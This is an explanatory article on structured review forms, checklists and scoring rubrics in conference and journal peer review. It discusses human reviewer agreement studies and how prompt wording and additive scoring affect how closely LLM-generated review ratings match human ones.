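# Structured review forms and mandatory checklists in automated peer review

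## What is a structured review form, and how does a language model fill one in?

In peer review, researchers assess a scholarly manuscript from their own field and report on its contributions and shortcomings. An editor or a committee then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Many journals and conferences collect the reports on a structured review form, a fixed set of text fields, questions and rating scales that every reviewer must complete. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now complete these forms too. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first credible machine reviews of full manuscripts to around 2023. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to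 the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

Manuscripts arrive at a journal all year round, and an editor finds reviewers for each one and decides whether to accept it. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the guidance of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal does not have to send a manuscript out for review or follow its reviewers' advice, whether they recommend accepting or rejecting it.

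Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where all papers are due by the same deadline. The International Conference on Machine Learning set a submission deadline of 28 January and a decision date of 30 April, with four weeks in between for writing reviews (ICML, 2026). The conference had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026).

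An area chair is a senior researcher who weighs a paper's reviews, leads the discussion after the authors have replied, and recommends a decision. NeurIPS (2026), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, tells its area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to look carefully at the comments. The scores are advisory, so an area chair may overrule even a unanimous set of reviewers, but must then give the authors a justification as thorough as a full review.

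### The NeurIPS 2026 form, field by field

A NeurIPS reviewer starts with a summary of the paper in the reviewer's own words. Criticism has no place there, since NeurIPS wants a summary that the authors would accept. Next comes a single field for strengths and weaknesses, where the reviewer writes a connected assessment of four named qualities. The reviewer then turns that assessment into four criterion scores, each a rating of one quality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The reviewing guidelines that NeurIPS (2026) publishes alongside the form define them roughly as follows:

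- Quality: the work is technically sound, and theory or experiments support its claims.
- Clarity: the paper is readable and well organised. At its best, an expert could reproduce the results from the text.
- Significance: other researchers or practitioners will probably use the results or build on them.
- Originality: the work offers new insight, which can come from evaluating existing methods as well as from inventing one.

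These definitions vary with the type of paper. Authors declare one of five contribution types. Reviewers should not penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, while a paper about a negative result must meet a higher standard of originality. Two papers may therefore both score 3 for quality for different reasons, and a human or machine reviewer who follows the guidance for a different type will apply the wrong criteria.

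After scoring the criteria, the reviewer asks the authors questions, ideally three to five whose answers could change the reviewer's mind. The next field covers limitations, and the reviewer can simply answer "yes" if the authors have dealt with them adequately. The overall rating runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The scale has no midpoint, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to use the two borderline ratings, 3 and 4, sparingly. Reviewers rate their confidence separately, from 1 for an educated guess to 5 for a reviewer who knows the related work and has checked the details carefully. The organisers warn area chairs that the confidence score "may be more a measure of personality". The last fields cover ethical concerns, formatting violations and the reviewer's agreement to the rules.

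Other venues use variations of this form. ICML's has almost the same fields, but reviewers must justify in the text any "fair" or "poor" rating they give on a criterion. At one recent edition, AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, dropped the general field for strengths and weaknesses and asked reviewers to choose an option and justify it for each of soundness, significance and novelty. The journal TMLR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) doesn't use criterion scores. Its reviewers answer yes or no, with an explanation, to whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings.

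### Checklists, rubrics and scoring

Conferences attach two kinds of checklist to these forms. In an author checklist, authors answer questions about their own paper when they submit it. NeurIPS requires one in every submission, on matters such as reproducibility and research ethics. In a reviewer checklist, the reviewer answers questions about the paper or about the review itself. The guide for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2025) has every reviewer state whether the paper may violate the conference's code of ethics and, if so, why. A 2025 form from ICML included a question on how well the reviewer knew the related literature, and authors could not see the answer.

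A rubric is a written description of what earns each score. In the NeurIPS rubric for the overall rating, a 5 goes to a technically solid paper with high potential value in at least one area of AI, and a 2 goes to a paper with, for example, technical flaws and weak evaluation. The rubric for the four criterion scores is much less detailed. The guidelines list what to consider under quality, but they label the scores only as excellent, good, fair and poor, so each reviewer has to decide what counts as "good".

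No formula connects the criterion scores to the overall rating in a NeurIPS review. The reviewer considers the criteria and then judges the paper as a whole, which is called holistic scoring. In additive scoring, the rating is calculated from the separate answers. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, built an additive version for language models. The model goes through a list of virtues and faults, adding a point for each virtue it finds and subtracting one for each fault, and the total is converted to a rating from 1 to 10. For example, if the list has six virtues and four faults, totals range from −4 to +6. A paper with four of the virtues and one of the faults has a total of 3, which a linear conversion turns into a rating of 7.3. Anyone can check how that rating was calculated, but a fatal error in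 the main proof subtracts only one point, the same as a missing comparison.

Checklists came to machine learning from medicine. In 1996 a group of trial researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a list of what the report of a randomised trial must contain, such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments. Similar lists followed for other kinds of medical study. These were reporting guidelines, meant to give readers the information they need to judge a study, so a report can include every item and still describe a bad trial. The computer scientist Joelle Pineau and colleagues adapted the idea into a reproducibility checklist for machine learning. NeurIPS had authors complete it in 2019 and introduced a broader paper checklist in 2021.

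### How a model completes the form

Before a language model can review a paper, researchers typically convert the PDF to text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, used a tool called MinerU to produce Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings, and then removed the related-work section, appendices, acknowledgements and references. These cuts shorten the input, but they can also remove material needed to fill in the form. For example, ICLR's presentation score covers how well a paper relates its work to earlier research, which the model must then rate without seeing the related-work section.

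Next the team writes the prompt, the text that the model receives. It usually opens with a role. The baseline prompt in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) begins "You are an ICLR reviewer" and tells the model not to invent data, experiments or citations. The guidelines and the form follow. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) takes its guidelines from the official websites of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and lists the form fields for each conference. A prompt can also include scoring rules that the human form lacks. One variant in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* requires the model to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when it is uncertain between them.

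Some teams send the whole form at once. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) turned each field into a numbered question, starting with the summary and moving on to a soundness rating from 1 to 4. Copying a form can leave in wording meant for another conference. In the ICLR set, the question about contribution still refers to the value of the results for "the broader NeurIPS community".

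The model then returns its answers, commonly as JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value and that other programs can read. The prompt in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) requires a summary, a list of strengths, a list of weaknesses and a confidence score from a fixed set of numbers, with no text outside the JSON object. The order of the fields matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it. Weaknesses listed before the rating therefore influence it, but if the rating comes first, the model writes its criticisms to follow a number it has already given. The order matters less for models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, since they may settle on a number before they reach the first field.

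Finally, a program extracts the numbers and, in most experiments, compares them with human reviewers' ratings of the same paper. OpenReview, the website these conferences use for reviewing, makes many such ratings public.

The simplest design is to prompt a general-purpose model. Wu and colleagues also describe systems trained on human reviews, such as OpenReviewer, a small model trained on 79,000 expert reviews, and systems that divide the paper among several models, with one assessing the experiments and another the clarity. In live reviewing, individual reviewers are still not allowed to use models in most of these ways. Even the more permissive of the two rules in ICML's *LLM Policy* (2026) let reviewers use a model only to understand a paper or polish a review. They could not ask it for strengths, weaknesses, questions or an assessment of quality, which make up nearly every field on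 the form.

### What the form is supposed to achieve

Having a model complete a form instead of writing a free report is meant to improve explanation, consistency and oversight. Separate fields are supposed to show the reasons for a verdict, so that an author with a 2 for soundness can find the fault that caused it. This works only if the listed fault really did cause the score. Fixed questions are supposed to make a model look for the same things in every paper and give the same answers on a second run. An area chair should also be able to spot a missing or unsupported answer faster in a form than in free prose.

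All of this can be tested, and a form could deliver one benefit without the others. For example, a model might give the same scores on every run but attach reasons that played no part in producing them. NeurIPS (2026) designed a trial that bears on whether structure helps human reviewers who work with a model. The trial randomly assigns each consenting reviewer, separately for each paper, to work without an LLM, with an LLM and minimal guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. Area chairs who do not know which condition applied then assess the reviews.

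### Measuring agreement

Most tests of these claims compare one set of scores with another. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the root mean squared error (RMSE). They square the gap between the model's rating and the human rating for each paper, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring makes large misses count for more. If a model is off by 1, 1 and 4 points on three papers, the average gap is 2 but the RMSE is the square root of 6, about 2.4.

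A small error can be easy to achieve because human ratings bunch together. In the test set of *Beyond Rating*, 44% of the human ratings were a 6 and 26% were a 5. A program that gave every paper a 6 without reading it would miss the human ratings by just under one point on average. GPT-5.2 missed by 1.14 points in the same test. Li and colleagues warn that a model can fit this cluster of scores without reviewing nearly as well as a human.

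For yes/no questions the usual measure is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. Suppose two reviewers answer one checklist question on 100 papers, and the papers on which they split divide evenly:

| | Second reviewer: yes | Second reviewer: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: yes | 85 | 5 |
| First reviewer: no | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 papers, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them says yes 90% of the time. Two reviewers who answered at random with that habit would both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of papers and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the reviewers actually covered:

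kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The table shows why 0.44 is less misleading than 90%: at least one reviewer answered no on 15 papers, and both did on only 5 of those. If the 90 agreements had been split evenly, 45 yes and 45 no, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Checklist answers tend to be mostly yes, because most of the questions are about things that most papers do.

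The intraclass correlation (ICC) serves for repeated ratings on a scale. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from real differences between papers, as opposed to differences between raters or runs:

ICC = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance among ratings of the same paper)

If the first variance is 1.5 and the second 0.5, the ICC is 0.75. When one model rates the same papers repeatedly, the ICC measures test-retest reliability. It depends on how much scores differ between papers as well as how consistent the model is, so a model that gives almost everything a 6 can have a low ICC even though its scores hardly change between runs. A high ICC is not evidence of validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, because a program that rated papers by their length would also give the same scores every time.

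## Do fixed questions and checklists help human reviewers?

Reviewers of the same paper often disagree, and a form can address only some of the causes. A fixed question about statistics might bring two reviewers closer to agreement if only one of them would otherwise have checked the statistics, but it won't help if both checked and came to opposite conclusions.

### How much reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two committees that worked independently. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

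| | Committee 1: accept | Committee 1: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2: accept | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2: reject | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Because the sample had so few accepted papers, a second committee could accept anywhere from about 38% to just over 60% of the papers that the first accepted.

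NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared two committees' decisions on 882 papers. Neither committee knew that a paper had a duplicate. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, whereas two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Kappa was about 0.35, against roughly 0.3 in 2014, so growth had not made the decisions noticeably less consistent. As in 2014, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. For 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers on the committee that had given the higher average score, which may have skewed the comparison.

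Many of the disagreements were mild. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that could easily have gone the other way, and if those cases count as agreement, the 23.0% disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. The organisers also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's comments on papers where the two had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in the other 7% they thought the other committee had been right. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. A fixed question is most likely to help in these cases.

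Reviewers in both experiments already used forms, though less detailed ones than today's. In 2021 they discussed originality, quality, clarity and significance in a single text field and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, with a description for each number. They also had to answer yes or no to whether the paper needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Because nearly every answer was no, raw agreement across the 882 papers was about 96%, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.11.

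Agreement is also low among journal reviewers. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. These figures mostly measure agreement between individual reviewers, so they should be lower than those for NeurIPS committees, which pool and discuss several opinions. Larger studies reported less agreement, probably because small studies tend to be published only when they find high agreement, so the true level may be even lower. Agreement did not depend on the discipline or on whether reviewers knew who the authors were.

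*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, however, reports that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed well about acceptance, though not about rejection, when agreement was measured with an alternative version of kappa. Some researchers also think some disagreement is healthy. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, and Bornmann and colleagues quote the view that very high agreement means some reviewers are redundant.

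To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 rating into three parts:

rating = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own view of this paper

The variance was 1.28 for the reviewers' shared view of a paper, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion that the other reviewers don't share. Once leniency is removed, unshared opinion makes up about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55). That part also includes plain mistakes, such as overlooking an error in a proof, because the model cannot separate mistakes from differences in taste.

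Cortes and Lawrence suspected that some of this variation came from the form. Reviewers commented on four qualities but had to combine them into one score. A reviewer who cared most about rigour and one who cared most about originality could agree on every detail and still give different scores. They suggested scoring the qualities separately and letting the program committee decide how to combine them. NeurIPS now collects separate scores but still leaves the weighting to each reviewer.

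### The Elsevier pilot

In August 2022 the publisher Elsevier added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals that had not used any before. They covered:

- the clarity of the study's objectives
- whether the methods had enough detail for others to repeat the work
- the statistics
- the tables and figures
- whether the data supported the conclusions
- the study's strengths
- its limitations
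- the structure of the manuscript
- the need for language editing

The last question had a yes/no menu and the rest had text boxes. Reviewers could skip any question. In *Structured peer review*, Malički and Mehmani (2024) analysed two reviews for each of 107 manuscripts from 23 of the journals.

Although the questions were optional, 92% of reviewers answered all nine. About half also pasted in an ordinary report, which they had probably written before they saw the questions. Without prompting, reviewers covered a median of four of the nine topics in these 105 reports. Most reports dealt with the methods (73%) and the statistics (71%), but only 16% asked the authors to state specific limitations, and only one asked them to emphasise the study's strengths.

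This is good evidence that fixed questions make reviewers address more topics, but it doesn't show how carefully they address them. An answer could be just "yes", and even the answers about methods, which were the longest, had a median length of 27 words. And a reviewer who left a topic out of an ordinary report may have checked it and found nothing wrong.

Reviewers agreed least on the statistics (52%) and on whether the data supported the conclusions (53%), two of the questions that matter most in deciding whether to trust a paper. They agreed most on the manuscript's structure (72%). Malički and Mehmani counted two reviewers as agreeing if they gave the same answer, even if they suggested different changes, which raises the percentages. But the percentages are shares of all 107 manuscripts, so skipped and "not applicable" answers lower them. Agreement on language editing, a yes-or-no question,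 was 58%. Reviewers probably differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate, and the question set no threshold.

The two reviewers made the same final recommendation for 41% of manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals from 2019 to 2021 and 30% across all Elsevier journals. In a sample of 107 manuscripts, the rise from 31% to 41% means about eleven more pairs of reviewers agreed. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size (p = 0.03).

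Even so, we can't tell from this comparison whether the questions caused the rise, because anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of submissions or the choice of reviewers, could have had the same effect. The pilot figure also compares only the first two reviews of each manuscript, and Malički and Mehmani could not get matching data for the earlier years. This matters because full agreement is less likely with more reviewers: if reviewers chose between two recommendations by tossing a coin, two would agree half the time and three only a quarter of the time. To separate the effect of the questions from that of other changes, Elsevier would have to randomly assign incoming manuscripts to the old or new form, at the same journals and in the same months.

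After the pilot, Malički and Mehmani rewrote the questions. In the original set, "yes" usually meant that all was well, but for three questions it meant that the authors had something to fix. The new set has eight questions, two for each standard section of a paper, and "yes" should mean the same thing throughout. Reviewers can answer "yes", "no" with a numbered list of changes, "not applicable" or "beyond my expertise". If they choose the last option, the editor knows that nobody has checked the point, which would be unclear from a blank box. In a companion article, Mehmani and Malički (2024) turned their questions into a checklist for reviewers.

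### Trials of reminders, checklists and feedback

The strongest evidence comes from two randomised trials at medical journals. One used CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, and the other used SPIRIT, its counterpart for trial protocols, the plans that researchers publish for their trials. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, randomly assigned manuscripts to normal review or to review with a reminder. The reminder was an email listing ten important items that authors often leave out. It asked reviewers to check for each one and to request whatever was missing. Speich and colleagues then measured how many of the ten items the published articles reported adequately:

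| Type of article | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results (243 articles) | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols (178 articles) | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the intervals rule out a large improvement. There was plenty of room for improvement, especially in the protocols, which omitted or poorly described more than half of the items.

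Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, read the reviews of 533 manuscripts to see where the reminder had failed, without knowing which reviewers had received it. Reviewers did respond to the reminder. With it, at least one reviewer asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% without it. The difference of 8.0 percentage points fell to 4.2 among the manuscripts that were eventually published, and to 2.6 when Ramirez and colleagues counted only the requests that authors had acted on. Authors fixed only about 55% of the items that reviewers queried.

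In the protocol trial, reminded reviewers also left most of the gaps without comment. They queried 21.4% of the items, but 53.9% were still inadequate in the published protocols. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may have no time for extra tasks and may not know the reporting guidelines any better than the authors do.

According to Speich and colleagues, two other randomised trials found a strong improvement with a more expensive approach, in which journals brought in an additional expert who persistently checked manuscripts against the guideline. In one of these trials, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well evaluated manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. The trial had only 24 manuscripts, but it fits with what Ramirez and colleagues found. A checklist seems to improve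 papers when someone is responsible for going through every item and making sure that authors respond.

Finke and Sexton, in *Impact of a Novel Checklist on the Peer Review Process*, tested whether a checklist improves the quality of reviews. In alternating months, the journal *American Family Physician* assigned manuscripts either to its usual process or to review with a new ten-question checklist. This assignment was only pseudorandom, since anyone who knew the schedule could predict a manuscript's group. Editors scored the reviews from 0 to 100%, and the average was 68.5% with the checklist and 65.7% without. Their scores for the manuscripts rose after revision by 15.7 points with the checklist and 12.6 without. Reviewing took about 45 days with the checklist and 37 without. All of these differences could be due to chance. With 78 manuscripts, the trial was too small to rule out a modest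 benefit. The editors also knew which manuscripts had gone through the checklist, so they might have favoured those manuscripts in their scoring. The journal still adopted a modified version of the checklist.

Another option is to keep the form and give reviewers feedback on how they have used it. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder. The feedback covered scoring habits, unlike the AI comments on draft reviews that ICLR tested in 2025. The form was already quite structured. Reviewers decided whether a proposal was eligible, scored it on 13 criteria and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Half the reviewers received reports comparing their own scoring with the whole committee's. The rest received only general information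 about the committee's scores.

The individual reports made no difference to agreement on the overall score. Before the feedback, two reviewers of the same proposal differed by an average of 2.0 points in the general group and 2.2 in the individual group. Afterwards, they differed by 1.8 and 1.9. Every reviewer got some kind of report, so the similar improvement in both groups could have come from the reports or from another year's experience. Even after the feedback, only about half of the pairs were within one point of each other.

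Everyone used the same form, so the trial could not show what the form itself contributed. It does show that reviewers can score 13 criteria and still disagree widely. The disagreement may have no single cause to fix. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that several factors, including differences between the reviewers, were associated with disagreement, but most of the effects were small.

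### Different answers to the same question

COSMIN, one of the more precise checklists, has detailed questions for judging studies of health questionnaires, such as studies that test whether a pain questionnaire gives stable results. In *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN*, Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues (2010) gave each of 88 raters three published articles to assess, with a manual but no training. They used 75 articles in total and analysed 114 checklist items.

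Raw agreement was above 80% for 68% of the items. But kappa was below 0.40, which Mokkink and colleagues consider poor, for 61% of them, and above 0.75 for only 6%. The raw figures are also flattering because of how the study counted agreement. If three raters said yes and two said no, the three counted as agreeing, so an almost even split still scored 60%. The items below show how much the results varied:

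| Question, in simplified wording | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study measure patients at least twice? | 100% | 1.00 |
| Did the article state the time between measurements? | 89% | 0.25 |
| Were the two measurements independent of each other? | 73% | 0.18 |
| Did the study have any important flaws? | 77% | 0.08 |
| Was the comparison measure a reasonable gold standard? | 62% | 0.00 |

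Lopsided answers partly explain some of the low kappas, because they pull kappa down even when raters mostly agree. On the question about the time between measurements, for example, 65 ratings were yes and 13 were no. More than a quarter of the items had lopsided answers. The answers to these items did little to separate good articles from bad ones, even if the raters were careful.

Other items required judgement. One question asked about important flaws, and raters had to decide for themselves what counted as important. It appears ten times in the results, in the sections for different kinds of study, and its kappa was below 0.30 in nine of them. Another question asked whether the article gave the percentage of missing answers, which a rater can settle by finding a number. Seven of its eight versions had a kappa of 0.39 or higher.

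Sometimes the article didn't contain the information raters needed, since authors rarely say, for instance, whether two measurements were independent. The manual's instructions were to answer "?" in such cases, but Mokkink and colleagues think many raters guessed or skipped the item.

Raters also applied their own standards. According to the manual, a popular health questionnaire does not qualify as a gold standard just because many researchers use it. Raters who believed otherwise could understand the question and still give what the manual considered the wrong answer. Others may have confused the quality of the study with the quality of the questionnaire, for example by judging whether a questionnaire's items were relevant instead of whether the researchers had properly investigated their relevance.

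Mokkink and colleagues improved the checklist's wording and manual, but most of their advice concerns the people who use it. They recommend that raters practise first and agree on thresholds in advance, such as how many missing responses are acceptable. Two raters should then rate each article independently and agree on a final answer. Conference reviewers rarely do any of this, and usually answer a form's questions alone, using their own thresholds.

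### Are the answers correct?

Agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their ratings are valid, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 reviews with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Among accepted papers, the overall rating had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best of the strong ones.

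The 2014 form also asked whether the paper could have a major impact, with two possible answers. For accepted papers, the answers had a weak correlation with citations (0.16), so the question captured something that the overall rating missed. But it didn't make reviewers more consistent. The correlation between the two committees' answers was 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall ratings, although the cruder scale may explain some of the difference. Reviewers' confidence scores predicted citations better (0.25) than either the impact answers or the overall ratings. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers both make reviewers more confident and attract more citations.

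Citations are a poor test of whether a reviewer was right about a proof or a statistical method, and the studies of forms and checklists had no better test. Malički and Mehmani did not assess whether reviewers' comments were correct. The CONSORT and SPIRIT trials measured how completely authors described their research, not how sound it was. These studies do support the claim that reviewers who receive fixed questions comment on more of the topics in them, but it is unproven whether they also judge those topics more accurately. Testing this would require giving manuscripts with known errors to reviewers randomly assigned to fill in a form or write a free report.

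## How should the form be worded, and how should its answers become a score?

Testing a new form on human reviewers is slow because new reviewers have to read every paper. With a language model, researchers can rerun the same papers and change only the form. The form's wording affects how closely the model's overall ratings match human ones, mostly by changing how generous the model is.

### Official guidelines and rewritten ones

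Li and colleagues, whose additive scoring appeared earlier, ran 1,500 randomly chosen ICLR 2024 submissions through three open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the baseline condition, the model received only the paper and a request for a rating from 1 to 10. In other conditions it also received the official reviewer guidelines of ICLR, NeurIPS or ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service for conferences on computational linguistics. ChatGPT then rewrote each set of guidelines as short instructions, leaving out administrative notes. The table gives the RMSE against each paper's average human rating, so lower is better:

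| Model | No guidelines | ICLR | NeurIPS | ARR | ICLR, rewritten | NeurIPS, rewritten | ARR, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.07 | 3.18 | 2.99 | 3.08 | 2.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 3.18 | 3.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 2.89 | 2.51 | 3.32 | 3.09 | 3.32 | 3.16 |

With the official texts, the NeurIPS guidelines produced the lowest error for all three models, but they produced the highest after ChatGPT rewrote the guidelines. The ARR guidelines, by contrast, worked better as short instructions. The exact wording therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of conference.

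Li and colleagues write that guidelines reduced the error for every model. But the error for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 3.06 with no guidelines, 3.08 with the rewritten NeurIPS text, and 3.18 with the official ARR text. These increases are too small to show that guidelines did harm, but they don't show a benefit either.

The comparison with the baseline is also flawed. The baseline prompt asked for a rating of "overall quality" without explaining the scale, while every prompt with guidelines also labelled the scores, such as 6 for a weak accept and 8 for an accept. Some of the improvement may come from the labels. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* supports this explanation, because its simplest prompt already had a labelled scale and adding reviewer guidelines reduced the average error only from 1.58 points to 1.53.

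A sample review suggests that the NeurIPS text may also have brought ratings closer to human ones just by giving the model more reasons to deduct points. With that text, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a paper a 6, citing numbered questions from the NeurIPS author checklist and criticizing the lack of error bars, a limitations section and a link to code. With a checklist based on low-quality human reviews, the same model gave the same paper an 8. Li and colleagues consider the first review more useful because its criticisms are specific and fixable. But the paper was an ICLR submission, so its authors had no reason to follow the NeurIPS checklist, and the model had not seen the appendix, where authors often put such details.

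### A constant guess does better

A program that gave every paper the average human rating would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the human ratings. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, provide the figures needed to estimate it for ICLR 2024. Before discussion, the variance between papers was 0.57 and the variance among ratings of the same paper was 2.18, with 3.86 reviews per paper on average. Averaging the reviews reduces the second variance but doesn't remove it:

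variance of the papers' average ratings = 0.57 + 2.18 / 3.86 ≈ 1.13

standard deviation = √1.13 ≈ 1.07

Ratings spread out further during discussion. The results in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 for the final ratings, which are probably the ones that Li and colleagues used. A constant guess would therefore have an RMSE of 1.1 or 1.2, compared with 2.07 for the best result in the table.

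A model can have a high RMSE even if its ratings carry some information about the papers, because RMSE also rises when a model rates every paper too generously. If human ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.2, a program that gives every paper an 8 has an RMSE of 3.2, and one that gives every paper a 7 has an RMSE of 2.3. Neither program uses the content of the papers, yet the difference between their RMSEs is about as large as the difference between using no guidelines and using the NeurIPS text.

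Li and colleagues say that without guidelines the model often gave the dataset's average rating as a safe guess. That can't be the average human rating, because the error would then have been about 1.2 instead of 3.06. The model's ratings more likely clustered around 8. Plots for Qwen3-30B-A3B show its ratings spreading out and moving closer to the human ones with the NeurIPS text, but the paper reports no correlations, so it is unclear how much better the model became at telling good papers from bad ones.

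### Why adding up points fails

Instead of using a conference's guidelines, a designer can derive a checklist from what reviewers actually write. Li and colleagues sorted human reviews into good, middling and bad, using signs such as length, references to other work and consistency between text and scores. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 reviews from each group and had it write a checklist of virtues and faults. The three models then either used the checklist as guidance for a holistic rating or added up points:

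| Model | Holistic, from good reviews | Holistic, from bad reviews | Additive, from good reviews | Additive, from bad reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.22 | 3.14 | 4.42 | 4.28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.13 | 3.06 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

It made little difference whether the checklist came from good or bad reviews, but additive scoring raised the error by about a point or more in every row. Its lowest error, 3.92 for DeepSeek-R1-32B with the checklist from middling reviews, was higher than any error from holistic scoring in the study.

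The formula itself may be to blame. With ten virtues and ten faults on the list, the total s lies between −10 and +10, and the prompt converts it to a rating:

rating = 1 + 9(s + 10) / 20, rounded to a whole number

A hypothetical paper might have nine of the ten virtues, including clarity, originality, thoroughness and shared code, but a main proof that is wrong. The error counts as only one fault, so s = 9 − 1 = 8 and the rating is 9.1, which rounds to 9. A human reviewer who found the error would reject the paper.

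Ordinary papers also score too high. To get a 5, close to the average at ICLR, a paper needs a total of −1, which means more faults than virtues, but most serious submissions address a relevant problem, explain their motivation and run reasonable experiments. Some items also overlap. The checklist from bad reviews has separate questions about strong performance against benchmarks and outperforming baselines, so one good table of results can earn two points. The errors above 4 are what we would expect if the program gave nearly every paper a 9. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models answered yes, so this explanation remains a guess.

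These results are stronger evidence against equal points and a fixed conversion than against checklists themselves. A designer could give a fatal error more weight, or let it cap the rating regardless of the other answers. A correction based on past papers could also lower the average to the human level. Li and colleagues did not test any of these changes.

### Average, error and ranking

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* distinguishes three kinds of agreement between a model and human reviewers that people often confuse. The model's average rating may be close to the human average. Its rating of each paper may be close to the human rating. Or it may rank the papers in a similar order, even if all its ratings are too high. The usual measure of ranking agreement is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

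The study ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions with ten prompts. The first five start from a plain review form and add or change instructions, and the other five vary the reviewer's tone or depth. The RMSE column follows from the errors that the study reports:

| Prompt | Average rating minus human average | Average error per paper | RMSE | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
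| Review form only | +1.46 | 1.58 | 1.86 | 0.377 |
| With reviewer guidelines | +1.40 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 0.392 |
| With conduct and ethics rules | +1.40 | 1.53 | 1.81 | 0.399 |
| With an area chair's selectivity | +0.20 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.387 |
| With past averages and a deduction | +0.05 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 0.321 |
| Standard | +1.33 | 1.46 | 1.74 | 0.423 |
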